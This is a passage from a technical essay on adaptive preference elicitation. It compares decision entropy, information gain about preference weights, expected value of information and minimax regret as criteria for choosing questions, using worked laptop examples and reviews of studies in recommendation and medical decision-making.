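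The surplus can also vanish because of the question. If there are only two laptops and the system asks "Laptop A or laptop B?", the answer is almost entirely about the decision. With the Bradley-Terry model, this question gains .316 bits about the weights and .313 about the decision. The difference of .003 arises because people make fewer mistakes when they prefer one laptop by a wide margin, so the answer also gives a little information about the size of the margin. If the error rate were constant, there would be no surplus.

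Four weights that sum to one can vary in three independent directions, but only one of these affects the lead of laptop A over laptop B. Each further laptop can make at most one more direction relevant. With ten dimensions, fifty varied laptops will usually make every direction relevant, so at the start of an interview nearly anything the system learns about the user bears on the choice. After a few answers, perhaps only three of the fifty still have a serious chance, and at most two directions matter much. I(W;A|D) can then be a large part of the total. The criteria should therefore disagree more towards the end of an interview than at the beginning, and more for short lists with many dimensions than for long lists with few.

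Even when the surplus is not zero, the system may select the same question under both criteria, because it selects whichever question ranks first.

### When the weights are worth learning

When we call information surplus, we assume that the list of options is final. Suppose that, halfway through the interview, the shop adds laptop C, which scores 8 for price, 3 for speed, 3 for battery and 9 for screen. It is cheap and slow like A, with a worse battery and a much better screen. A remains best under W1, where it is worth 6.7 and C is worth 6.1, but C is now best under W2, where it is worth 6.7 and A is worth 6.5. B remains best under W3 and W4. The decision distribution before any answers is now .375 for A, .25 for B and .375 for C.

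"Battery or screen?" used to provide no information about the decision. It now provides an expected .398 bits, almost as much as the .412 bits from "Price or speed?". A system that had already asked it would now benefit from having the answer, though it had no good reason to ask at the time. The same would be true if A had sold out and C had replaced it, or if someone had corrected an error in the score matrix.

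Questions should target the weights if the answers will also be used for later choices. A shop that expects the same customer to buy a monitor next month, or an investment adviser whose list of funds changes every week, needs to learn preferences that apply beyond the current options. However, the weights may not mean the same thing in the next choice, because a weight depends on the range of scores among the options.

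A user may also want a full ranking, for example to have a second choice if the first is unavailable. The ranking lies between the best option and the weights. The weights determine the ranking, which determines the best option, so for any question

gain about the best option ≤ gain about the ranking ≤ gain about the weights

and a system can compute the middle quantity with the same samples, by recording the whole order for each set of weights instead of only the winner. If the user needs a shortlist of three, it can record the top three.

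Another reason to learn the weights is to explain the decision. Zoe, the manager in Bhattacharjya and Kephart's example, could hire Alice without saying how much she values good references. She might want to know that if she had to defend the decision to a committee or to the candidate who came second. A system that stops asking questions as soon as the best option is clear can show that Alice ranks first under nearly all the weights consistent with Zoe's answers, but it can't show what Zoe's priorities are.

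Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, raise a related worry about experiments. They point out that methods that focus on the decision usually assume the model of the outcomes is correct, and that effects missing from the model can change which decision is best. If that happens, a system that has collected only data relevant to the old decision may have little that is relevant to the new one.

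A system does not have to choose one extreme. It can count the surplus at a discount and score each question by

I(D;A) + λ × I(W;A|D)

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the decision counts, and at λ = 1 the score is weight information gain. With the original two laptops, "Price or speed?" scores .412 for any λ and "Battery or screen?" scores .531 × λ, so the system asks about price and speed first unless λ is above .78. A small λ also serves as a tie-breaker. When no question would teach the system much about the decision, it can at least ask one that would help with the next purchase. The drawback is that someone has to decide what λ should be, and a bit of knowledge about the weights has no obvious price.

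### Methods that target the weights

In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017), Pallone, Frazier and Henderson worked out the theory of weight information gain for questions in which the user picks a favourite from a few options. They assume that users' mistakes do not depend on how close the options are. The flat 10% error rate for the laptop questions fits this assumption, but the Bradley-Terry model violates it.

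Under this assumption, an answer teaches exactly as much about the weights as about the user's true preference on the question itself. Take a choice between two things. If the system thinks the user truly prefers the first with probability u, and users make mistakes with probability e, the gain is

h(u(1 − e) + (1 − u)e) − h(e)

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Nothing else about the question matters. The gain is largest when u is one half, where it equals 1 − h(e). For e = .1 this is .531 bits, so "Battery or screen?" has the highest score that any such question could have. To learn the weights as fast as possible, a system should always ask the question that divides its beliefs most evenly. It uses the options only as material for questions.

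Decision information gain can never exceed weight information gain, so it is also at most .531 bits per question. If fifty laptops are equally likely to be the best, the decision entropy is 5.6 bits, and removing it takes at least eleven questions, even if the surplus is always zero.

The maximum doesn't depend on the earlier answers. Pallone and colleagues used this to prove that always asking a question with the ideal split reduces the entropy of the weights as fast as any strategy can, however many questions the system asks. They call this rule *entropy pursuit*. They also proved that such a question always exists if the system can invent options freely and all mistakes are equally likely. With a fixed catalogue, there may be no such question, but they show that a nearly ideal split reduces the entropy almost as fast.

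They then compared entropy pursuit with a *knowledge-gradient* policy, which chooses each question to minimise the expected number of errors afterwards. An error is a wrong prediction of which of two randomly drawn items the user would prefer. The items were 13,108 physics papers from 2014, and the users were simulated. In the main comparison, users gave their true preference 70% of the time and otherwise picked at random. A choice between two papers therefore matched the user's true preference 85% of the time and could remove at most 0.39 bits of uncertainty.

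Over 100 simulated interviews for each setting, the two policies performed similarly on the entropy of the weights and the rate of wrong predictions, even with noisier answers or better initial information about the user. The knowledge gradient needed far more computation. For each question, the program drew 15 papers, which make 105 possible pairs. Entropy pursuit scores those 105 pairs, while the knowledge gradient checks each one against all 105 pairs that might appear in the test, about 11,000 combinations. Entropy pursuit could have considered 149 papers instead of 15 with that much computation. Pallone and colleagues conclude that entropy pursuit is the better choice in practice.

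The rule about the weights needs less computation and did as well as the rule about errors, but the test doesn't involve the kind of decision a shopper faces, so this result is not good evidence against focusing on the decision. The program has to predict which of two random papers the user prefers, and almost any aspect of the user's taste will matter for some pair. Almost everything it learns is therefore useful, so the two policies should perform alike. Finding the best item on a fixed list is different, because the user's taste in the other 13,107 papers matters only if it helps to find the favourite.

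Pallone and colleagues also prove that the error rate cannot fall below a certain level unless the entropy of the weights falls too. When the test is a choice between two items, as it was in all their simulations, this level is zero or negative, so the bound does not limit the error rate or link it to entropy. They acknowledge that the bound is least useful in this case.

Pallone and colleagues advise against using entropy to decide how many options to show, and their results suggest that it may mislead. Measured by entropy, offering three papers is always better than offering two, because a choice among three can carry more information. But when answers were noisy or the initial information was good, the knowledge-gradient policy's predictions improved faster with pairs.

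*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) uses weight information gain in a setting where examining the options themselves takes substantial resources. Simulating a candidate design shows how it performs, while asking the user a question helps show which kind of performance matters. *QUIVER* compares three actions: simulating a design, asking the user to choose between two designs, and asking the user to adjust one objective until two designs seem equally good. It takes the action with the largest expected benefit per unit of budget. A choice uses 1 unit, an adjustment 1.15 and a simulation 5, out of a budget of 500.

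The program measures the benefit of a question as the expected fall in the entropy of the weights, which Burnat describes as a proxy for decision quality. It measures the benefit of a simulation as the expected rise in the utility of the best design found so far. It therefore compares bits with units of utility. Both are meant to stand for lower regret, but the conversion between them is arbitrary. If we expressed all utilities in units a tenth the size, simulations would look ten times as valuable relative to questions.

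In tests with simulated users, *QUIVER* did best on the two difficult problems. On the hardest, it ended with an average regret of 2.82, compared with 3.77 for a version that asked no questions and 3.90 for versions that could ask only one type. But each version was run only five times, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.5, so a difference of about 1 could well be due to chance. On the other difficult problem, its average regret was 2.14, compared with 2.24 for the versions that could ask only one type of question.

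On the hardest problem, the versions restricted to one type of question asked the user hundreds of questions and still did no better than the version that asked none. By then they presumably had very good estimates of the user's weights, but they had not found the best designs for those weights. *QUIVER* asked an average of 36 questions and used most of the budget for simulations. None of the versions scored questions by their effect on the decision, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so would have helped. Burnat concedes that entropy may not capture every aspect of decision quality.

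### Evidence for targeting the decision

Filstroff and colleagues compare the two targets most directly, in a medical problem. Their program can select earlier patients' records by how much information each record is expected to give about the best treatment for a new patient, the model's parameters, or the new patient's outcome under a treatment. The study also included random selection and two simpler rules.

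Filstroff and colleagues used three data sets. One was artificial, with 400 cases and four possible decisions. Another had 747 real patients with artificial outcomes and three possible decisions. The third had 606 real patients with suspected knee osteoarthritis, and the decision was when to schedule the next examination: after 12, 24, 36 or 48 months, or later. The program started with 50 or 100 records and looked up ten more. The team repeated this 200 times for each method and data set, with a different new patient each time.

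Selecting records for their information about the best treatment produced the highest proportion of correct decisions on all three data sets. The difference was largest for the knee patients, where the other methods hardly improved the decisions. This method also reduced decision entropy the fastest, but that is less impressive because it is what the method is designed to do.

The advantage arises because, in this model, the records most informative about the parameters are roughly those whose outcomes are hardest to predict. These may belong to patients unlike the new one or concern a treatment that has almost no chance of being the best. Selecting records for their information about the new patient's outcomes also performed poorly overall, because it can favor records that only make predictions about a bad treatment more precise.

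Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) reached a similar conclusion about physical measurements in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*. Their method, GoBOED, chooses the measurement that minimises the expected cost of the decision that follows, where the decision must also meet certain requirements with high probability. It does not use decision entropy. They compared GoBOED with choosing the measurement most informative about all the parameters.

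In the simplest of three examples, a sensor has to locate the source of a signal, but only the source's vertical position matters for the decision. The centre of the area is the most informative place for the sensor overall, but any place in a broad horizontal band is about equally good for finding the vertical position alone. In another example, health officials can count infections on one day of an epidemic before setting quarantine rates. Day 5 is the most informative, but days 7 to 11 lead to cheaper quarantine plans. In the last example, a doctor can take one blood sample before setting the dose of a drug. Hour 17 is the most informative time, but a sample at hour 22 or 23 generally leads to a lower dose.

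Go and colleagues also prove a theorem that resembles the split between decision and surplus. If the requirements depend on only some directions in the parameter space, a measurement that reduces uncertainty only in the other directions does not affect the gradient their program follows to find a better design. For the laptops, those other directions would be changes in the weights that leave A's lead over B the same. Decision entropy ignores these changes too, as well as changes in the lead that are too small to alter the winner, such as the difference between W1 and W2.

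Maximising information loses little in the drug example, because every sampling time from about hour 15 to hour 23, including the most informative one, is nearly optimal for the decision. In the epidemic example, however, the most informative day falls outside the range that is good for the decision. The comparison is also a little rough, because in simulated cases where no plan met the requirements, Go and colleagues filled in the average cost of the plans that did. The method is also slow. Evaluating one measurement day with the epidemic model took more than six minutes, after a separate training stage.

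Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, likewise argue that experiments designed to learn parameters are not ideal for decisions such as medical diagnosis and product pricing. The programs in all these studies collect facts about patients, epidemics and drugs, and the preferences are given from the start, so nobody answers questions about what they want. Ciomek and colleagues are closer to the laptop problem, since they select comparisons between options to find the one a particular person would like best.

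The advantage may be smaller with preferences. In Filstroff and colleagues' model, each treatment has its own set of parameters, so a record about one treatment gives no information about the others, and much of what the program could learn is irrelevant to the new patient. A user's weight on price, however, affects the utility of every laptop. With ten dimensions, the program has only nine independent weights to learn, whereas in the medical model it has an entire unknown curve to learn for each treatment. The medical results probably carry over best to choices with many dimensions and only a few serious options, where most of the weights can change a great deal without changing which option is best.

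## Entropy reduction compared with the loss from a wrong choice

Decision entropy depends only on how likely each option is to be the best, not on how much the user would lose by taking the second best. A system that minimises decision entropy can therefore use its questions on choices that hardly matter.

### Two nearly identical laptops

Suppose the shop replaces laptop A with two models, A1 and A2, which are the same except that A1 has the better battery and A2 the better screen. Laptop B is now average on both:

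| | Price | Speed | Battery | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| A2 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The four possible sets of weights are the same as before, but the system is now 90% sure that the user cares more about price than speed:

| | Probability | Utility of A1 | Utility of A2 | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | .45 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| W2 | .45 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
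| W3 | .05 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| W4 | .05 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 |

A1 and A2 each have a .45 chance of being the best option and B has a .10 chance, so the decision entropy is 1.369 bits. We assume for now that users never make mistakes. Either answer to "Battery or screen?" rules out A1 or A2 and leaves nine-to-one odds in favour of the remaining A option over B. The remaining entropy is .469 bits, so the gain is .900 bits. "Price or speed?" has a .9 chance of the answer "price", which leaves A1 and A2 equally likely (1 bit), and a .1 chance of the answer "speed", which leaves only B (0 bits). The expected remaining entropy is .900 bits, so the gain is only .469 bits.

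But a user who gets the wrong one of A1 and A2 loses just .2 points of utility. A user who wants speed and gets either of them instead of B loses 1.7 or 1.9. The *expected value of information* takes these amounts into account. It is the expected rise in the utility of the recommended option from asking a question:

EVOI = Σ P(answer) × max E[U(option) | answer] − max E[U(option)]

Each maximum is over the options, because the system recommends the one with the highest expected utility. Before any questions, A1 and A2 each have an expected utility of 6.42 and B has 4.98. The answer "battery" raises A1 to 6.52 and "screen" raises A2 to 6.52, so "Battery or screen?" is worth .10. After "price", the system recommends A1 or A2, and after "speed" it recommends B, in both cases with an expected utility of 6.60. "Price or speed?" is therefore worth .18, nearly twice as much as the question that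 reduces entropy more.

The same numbers can be read as regret. Asking a question doesn't change the value of the user's best option, so any increase in the recommendation's expected utility reduces expected regret by the same amount. Without any questions, the expected regret is .27. "Battery or screen?" lowers it to .17 and "Price or speed?" to .09.

The two criteria also differ in which answers contribute to a question's score. In the original two-laptop example, all the information gained from "Price or speed?" comes from the answer "price", while all of the question's value comes from "speed", the only answer that changes the recommendation.

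This makes the value of information sensitive to mistakes in the answers. If the answers about the new laptops are right only 90% of the time, "Battery or screen?" is still worth .08, but "Price or speed?" is worth nothing, because after the answer "speed" all three laptops have the same expected utility. The two questions are worth the same at an accuracy of 95%. The battery question reduces entropy more in both cases.

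### The option that is never the best

A second example concerns the recommendation itself. There are two equally likely users and three options:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| User 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Expected utility | 5 | 5 | 8 |

C is never the best option, so its probability in the decision distribution is zero. Yet it has by far the highest expected utility, so a system that had to stop asking questions now should recommend it. If the system instead recommended the option most likely to be best, it would pick A or B and lose 10 points half the time.

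The additive model can produce this pattern. Suppose options A, B and C score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (8, 8) on two dimensions, and there are two equally likely users, one who cares only about the first dimension and one who cares only about the second. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* points out that when utility is linear, an option's expected utility is its utility at the average weights. The average weights here are (.5, .5), which neither user has, and C is the best option at those weights, with a utility of 8 against 5 for A and B.

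A question that identifies the user gains 1 bit and raises the expected utility from 8 to 10, so it is worth 2 points. If C were not on the list, the same question would still gain 1 bit but would be worth 5 points, because the system would have no safe compromise to choose without asking.

A system can avoid part of the problem by using entropy only to choose questions and expected utility to choose the recommendation. It then has to keep C as a candidate. Escamocher and colleagues' method would drop C because it considers only options that are best for at least one sampled set of weights.

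### Choosing a prenatal test

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied the value of information to a pregnant woman's decision about testing for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Both available tests increase the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling is riskier than amniocentesis, but it is more accurate and can be done earlier in the pregnancy. Doctors at the time recommended testing to all women over 35, but the paper showed that the best choice depends considerably on how the woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

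Their model has 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. They treat the utility of each outcome as uncertain, with a prior estimated from the preferences of women interviewed for an earlier study. The questions are *standard gambles*. The woman imagines a choice between some outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If she prefers the certain outcome, its utility is greater than p, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

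Since p can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many questions about each outcome. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the program needs to evaluate only a few of them. The expected utility of any plan (for example, "have amniocentesis, and continue the pregnancy whatever the result") is a straight line when plotted against the utility of a single outcome. The best plan changes only where two of these lines cross, and the most valuable p is always at such a crossing. This argument assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, and the researchers use an approximation when the utilities are dependent. They also prove that the number of plans that could be best grows no faster than the size of the decision tree.

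The program keeps asking questions until the expected regret falls below a threshold. Chajewska and colleagues tested it on the recorded preferences of 51 women, estimating the prior from four fifths of the women and simulating interviews with the rest. With the looser of two thresholds, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and the average utility loss was 0.01 to 0.04. With the stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. The program usually overestimated its expected loss, so it tended to ask more questions than necessary.

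The questions were also fairly easy. On average, the p in the first question was .41 away from the point where the woman would have been indifferent. Standard interviews keep adjusting p until they reach that point, where people's answers are least reliable.

Some losses were well above average. With the looser threshold, one recommendation led to a loss of .28, more than a quarter of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. With the stricter threshold, the largest loss was .087.

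### Guarding against the worst case

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, object to averages because a recommendation that is nearly optimal in expectation is "often of cold comfort" to a user for whom it turns out badly. They report that clients of automated purchasing systems did not want to risk missing possible savings, even if the odds of doing so were low. They also doubt that designers can find reasonable priors for a wide range of users.

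Their alternative needs no probabilities, only a set of utility functions that the user might have. They define it in three steps:

- The *pairwise regret* of recommending x instead of y is the most that any of these utility functions gives for U(y) − U(x).
- The *maximum regret* of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available option.
- The *minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret of any option, and the system recommends the option that achieves it.

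In the example with two users, A and B have a maximum regret of 10 and C has a maximum regret of 2, so the system recommends C. In the example with near-twin laptops, A1, A2 and B all have a maximum regret of 1.9, and the user being nine times as likely to care about price doesn't change this. "Battery or screen?" lowers the minimax regret to 1.7, whatever the answer. "Price or speed?" lowers it to 0.2 if the user says "price" and to 0 if the user says "speed". The question about price and speed is better by a much wider margin in the worst case than on average.

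Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge two standard criticisms of minimax regret. One is that the rule is too cautious, and that a decision maker who can't find a prior should form a subjective one. The other is that adding an option can change the recommendation even if the system doesn't recommend the new option. Suppose one possible user values X at 10 and Y at 6, and another values X at 4 and Y at 7. X has a maximum regret of 3 and Y of 4, so the system recommends X. Now add Z, which the first user values at 0 and the second at 12. The maximum regrets become 8 for X, 5 for Y and 10 for Z, so the system switches to Y. Expected utility, with the two users equally likely, favours X both times.

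They respond to the criticism that the approach is too cautious by arguing that a few well-chosen questions can reduce the maximum regret to a very low level. They tested this on simulated users who were renting a car or buying a house. To find the best recommendation, the program builds a list of rival configurations, adding whichever one would cause the most regret. In the car problem, it needed only 63 of the roughly 62 billion possible configurations.

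Each question was whether some part of the utility function lay above a certain value. One strategy was to always ask about the part with the widest range of possible values. The *current solution* strategy was to ask only about parts that affect either the current recommendation or the rival that would cause the most regret. For cars, the current solution strategy reduced the average minimax regret from 18% of the best possible utility to under 2% in 80 questions. For houses, it reduced it from 40% to under 5% in about 120. Asking about the widest range did much worse because it included questions about combinations of features that no available product has, and the answers couldn't affect the choice.

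Reducing the regret for cars almost to zero took about 160 questions. Boutilier and colleagues concede that this may be a lot for an ordinary purchase, though not when the stakes are high. The simulated users never made mistakes, and a single wrong answer could invalidate the guarantee. For comparisons between whole options, they suggest asking the user to choose between the current recommendation and the alternative that could beat it by the most, but they did not test this.

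A question has several possible answers, so the system also needs a way to combine the regret that would remain after each one. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier compared scoring a question by its least helpful answer with averaging over its answers, weighted by their probability. The average worked considerably better, partly because the worst-case score can get stuck when every question has an unhelpful answer. The average requires some of the probabilities that minimax regret was meant to avoid, but only for choosing questions.

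### A million items

The value of information is harder to compute for a large catalogue. The program has to find the best item after each possible answer to each question, and a million items make 500 billion pairs to ask about. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* describes an earlier shortcut by Viappiani and Boutilier. The program starts with any two items, works out which item it would recommend after each answer, and replaces the pair with those two recommendations. It repeats this until the pair stops changing, then asks the user about that pair.

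If users make no mistakes, no step of this procedure can lower the value of the question. After the original question, some users get the first recommendation and the rest get the second. If users are instead asked which of the two they prefer, each gets the better one, so the result can't be worse. With noisy answers, the value can drop slightly. Every step still requires searching the whole catalogue for each answer.

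The newer method allows imaginary items. It describes each item by a list of numbers and lets these vary freely, so standard machine-learning software can choose the question by smooth optimisation. The program then finds the real items it would recommend after each answer to the imaginary question, and asks about those. With a million books and 500 sampled users, the fastest version took about one second to choose either a pair or a set of five. A method that builds the set by searching the real catalogue took 4.3 seconds for a pair and 17.6 seconds for five.

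The new method's questions were often about as good as those from slower methods. In a test with 5,000 artificial items, it took five questions to reduce the average regret from 10.45 to 1, compared with seven for the alternatives. With 1,682 films, it needed six questions to cut regret by 90%, the same as an exhaustive search of the pairs, while a simple method based on the favourite films of randomly sampled users needed five. With 200,000 books, the new method's first question was worth about .076, compared with .089 for other methods.

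*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* criticises information gain because often only a small part of the information is relevant to the decision. This criticism applies to information gain about the weights, but not to decision entropy.

For a short list, the value of information is easier to compute than decision entropy. With additive utilities, the program needs only the average weights after each answer and the best option for those averages, whereas decision entropy requires finding the best option for every sample.

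### What entropy has in its favour

The value of information adds up gains and losses for different possible users, which requires a point of utility to mean the same for all of them. If we double all the utilities of the users who care about price in the near-twins example, "Battery or screen?" is worth .19 instead of .10 and now ranks above "Price or speed?", which is still worth .18. The doubling doesn't change which laptop any user would choose, and even perfect answers to comparisons between laptops couldn't show whether it was right. Requiring the weights to sum to one fixes the scale, but only by convention. Decision entropy depends only on which option is best for each user, so the doubling doesn't change it.

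Boutilier and colleagues accept that a ranking is enough to find the best option. But they argue that without a measure of preference strength, a system can't determine how good a second-best option is, and therefore whether more questions are worth asking.

A low decision entropy does at least guarantee that the system is unlikely to be wrong, provided its posterior is correct. If it recommends the option with the largest probability of being the best, p_max, then

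probability of error = 1 − p_max ≤ H(D)/2

with the entropy in bits. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, prove this by starting with two options. The probability of error is then the smaller of p and 1 − p. Plotted against p, it rises in a straight line from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0. Half the entropy has the same values at both ends and in the middle, but it curves outwards in between, so it is never lower.

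They extend the proof to more than two options by induction. Let the likeliest option have probability a, and merge it with another option of probability b. Assume the bound holds for the shorter list, so that its probability of error, 1 − (a + b), is at most half of its entropy. Splitting the merged option again adds b to the probability of error and (a + b) × h(b/(a + b)) to the entropy, where h is the entropy of a two-way choice. The proof for two options shows that b is at most half of this added entropy, so the bound also holds for the longer list, and therefore for a list of any length.

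When the entropy is above 2 bits, the bound is uninformative, because a probability of error can never exceed 1. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists a second bound, 1 − 2^(−H), which is tighter whenever the entropy is above 1 bit. The near-twins have an entropy of 1.369 bits, so the two bounds are .68 and .61. The true probability of error is .55.

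*Fano's inequality* works in the other direction and shows that high entropy makes errors unavoidable. With n options and a probability of error e,

h(e) + e × log₂(n − 1) ≥ H(D)

*Quantum information theory* gives a short proof that splits the uncertainty about the best option into two parts: whether the system's guess is right, and which option is best if it isn't. If the guess is wrong with probability e, the first part is h(e). The second is at most e log₂(n − 1) bits, because a wrong guess leaves n − 1 options. The probability of error must therefore be at least .40 for the near-twins, and at least .37 for fifty laptops with 3 bits of entropy.

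A bound on regret follows from the bound on error. Let L be the most that a user could lose by taking the likeliest option. If the option is right, the regret is zero, and otherwise it is at most L, so

expected regret ≤ L × (1 − p_max) ≤ L × H(D)/2

Recommending the option with the highest expected utility cannot raise the expected regret, so the bound holds for that rule too. When L is 1.9, reducing the entropy to .105 bits keeps the expected regret below .1.

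The bound is often much larger than the true expected regret. For the near-twins before any questions, the bound is 1.9 × 1.369/2 = 1.30, while the true expected regret is .27. With L fixed at 1.9, the bound averages .45 after "Battery or screen?" and .86 after "Price or speed?", while the true figures are .17 and .09. It ranks the questions in the wrong order because L is the same for every mistake. Once the user has said "price", however, the largest possible loss is .2. Using that as L, with 1 bit of entropy, gives a bound of .2 × 1/2 = .10, which equals the true expected regret.

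Fano's inequality has no counterpart for regret. A system that has to guess between A1 and A2 is wrong half the time, but each mistake causes a regret of only .2. A lower limit on regret would need a minimum gap between the best and second-best options, but this gap can be arbitrarily small when the weights can take any value.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to merge options that are nearly equal. If the system treats A1 and A2 as one option, the decision distribution becomes .9 and .1. The expected gain is then zero for "Battery or screen?" and .469 bits for "Price or speed?", so the system asks the more valuable question first. It still has to pick one of the two laptops, with an expected loss of .10 if the user says "price".

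Merging nearly equal options requires a threshold for how close they must be, and closeness depends on the user. A1 and A2 differ by .2 for the users in the example but by 2 points for someone who cares only about the battery, so the system should compare the options' utilities under the current posterior and not just their scores. Nearly equal options can also form a chain. If each of ten laptops is .2 better than the last, every neighbouring pair looks equal, but the first and tenth differ by 1.8 points. Merging also doesn't help with option C in the example with two users.

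Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, offer a more general solution, which builds the loss into the definition of entropy. Their measure comes from earlier work in statistics. It starts with the actions available at the end and the loss from each action, given the truth. The uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best action:

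H_loss = min E[loss(action, truth)]

where the minimum is over the actions. The score of a question is the expected fall in H_loss. Like ordinary entropy, H_loss can rise after a particular answer but never rises on average.

Different losses give different criteria. If the action is to recommend an option and the loss is regret, H_loss is the expected regret, and the amount a question is expected to reduce it is the value of information. If the loss is 0 for the best option and 1 for any other, H_loss is the probability of error. A designer can also count a loss only when the regret exceeds some tolerance. This has much the same effect as merging but adjusts to the user automatically.

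Ordinary entropy is also a special case, in which the action is to announce a probability for each option and the loss is −log₂ of the probability announced for the option that is actually best. The best action is to announce one's true beliefs, and its expected loss is H(D). Minimising decision entropy is therefore the right policy for a system whose final task is to publish a forecast of which laptop the user likes best. A shopper, however, wants a laptop and uses the forecast only to choose one.

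The final action may also be a shortlist. Neiswanger and colleagues consider someone who can make several guesses and keeps the best. In the example with two users, a system that can show two options should show A and B, and each user will pick the one worth 10. Asking who the user is still gains 1 bit, but it no longer improves the result. It was worth 2 points when the system could recommend only one option. Neiswanger and colleagues tested their method on artificial and scientific search problems, not on people's preferences.

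If the utilities are on a meaningful scale, for instance because the scores are prices or the user has answered standard gambles, it seems simplest to use expected regret directly, as Guo and Sanner did.

### A comparison in medical diagnosis

*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares questions chosen to reduce entropy with questions chosen to reduce expected loss, in diagnosing diseases rather than learning preferences. A program is given a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and can ask up to ten questions before it names a leading diagnosis and a list of alternatives for the doctor to consider. The answers come from a public dataset of patient records covering 49 diseases. Half of the loss is for a wrong leading diagnosis and half for leaving out plausible alternatives, with severe diseases counting double.

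Zhou and colleagues ran two versions of the program that differed only in whether they chose questions to reduce expected loss or the entropy of the diagnosis. The expected-loss version ended with a 21.5% lower loss and asked slightly fewer questions, 3.6 on average instead of 4.0. It left out a severe alternative in 30% of cases, compared with 39% for the entropy version. Its leading diagnosis was no more accurate (96.4% against 96.6%), so the improvement came entirely from the list of alternatives. The entropy of the diagnosis did not measure mistakes in that list.

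In a separate test on 980 cases, each version could ask only one question. The two versions asked different questions in 61% of cases. Choosing by expected loss made the leading diagnosis correct 3.0 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). Most of the benefit was in the roughly one-third of cases that were most uncertain at the start, where the difference was 6.8 points.

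In one case, a patient with a cough had viral pharyngitis, a throat infection. The version guided by entropy asked about pain, which reduced its entropy, but it then diagnosed a different respiratory infection. The other version asked about sweating and made the correct diagnosis, although its entropy rose slightly.

Across all the cases, the remaining entropy after one question was practically the same for both versions. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that results can differ even when the remaining uncertainty is the same. Both versions planned two questions ahead, which may be why the entropy-guided version had not reduced entropy more than the other after the first question. The test therefore does not show how a purely greedy entropy rule would have done.

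The comparison also favours the loss-guided version because it measures performance by the loss that version was built to minimise. Zhou and colleagues chose the extra penalty for missing a severe disease themselves, and they admit that their weights only approximate the real consequences. In an interview about laptops, the system would have to estimate how bad a mistake would be from the same uncertain preference weights that determine which laptop is best.

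## Looking several questions ahead and deciding when to stop

The scores described so far treat each question as if it were the last one the system will ask, an approach called *greedy selection*. This keeps the computation manageable, but it can miss questions that are useful only in combination with others, and it makes deciding when to stop difficult.

### Two answers that count only together

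In the earlier example of laptops A and B, suppose the system is 90% sure that the user cares more about price than speed, and that answers to "Price or speed?" are right only 80% of the time. Laptop A has an expected utility of 6.42 and B has 4.98. If the system recommends A now, there is a 10% chance that the user loses an average of 1.8 points, so the expected regret is 0.18.

The answer "speed" lowers the probability that A is best from .90 to .69, and "price" raises it to .97. The system recommends A either way, so the question's expected value of information is exactly 0. The question still provides .105 bits of information about the decision, because the average entropy falls from .469 to .364 bits.

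Now suppose the system asks twice, with independent errors. (In practice it would need two different questions about the same trade-off, since people tend to repeat themselves.) Two "speed" answers come from a user who wants speed with probability .1 × .8² = .064, and from a user who wants price with probability .9 × .2² = .036. B is now the likelier choice. Switching to it gains 1.8 points on average in the first case and loses 1.8 in the second, so the pair of questions is worth

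(.064 − .036) × 1.8 = .05 points

although each question is worth nothing by itself. The system needs the second question only if the first answer is "speed", so the plan takes 1.26 questions on average and pays if a question costs the user less than .04 points.

A longer plan does better. The best one rejects B as soon as "price" answers outnumber "speed" answers, and recommends B once "speed" is four ahead. It is worth .13 points and takes 1.9 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if the penalty per question is no more than about .067 points. A system that looks one question ahead would not ask even if the penalty were close to zero.

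Entropy avoids this problem because any answer that can shift the odds on the laptops has a positive gain, even if it can't shift them far enough to change the recommendation. But an entropy rule can also prolong an interview when further questions aren't worth asking. After an error-free answer of "price", the decision entropy between the nearly identical laptops A1 and A2 is a full bit, so the rule still favors more questions. Yet the expected regret is only .10 points, which is the most that any number of further questions could recover. If the burden of answering one question is equivalent to losing .12 points, the interview should stop.

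This gives two simple tests. The system should ask the best single question if it is worth more than it costs, and should stop if the expected regret is smaller than the cost of one question. With laptops A and B and a cost of .05, neither condition is met, since the one-step value is 0 and the expected regret is .18. The system has to plan more than one question ahead to find that it should continue.

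### Planning the interview

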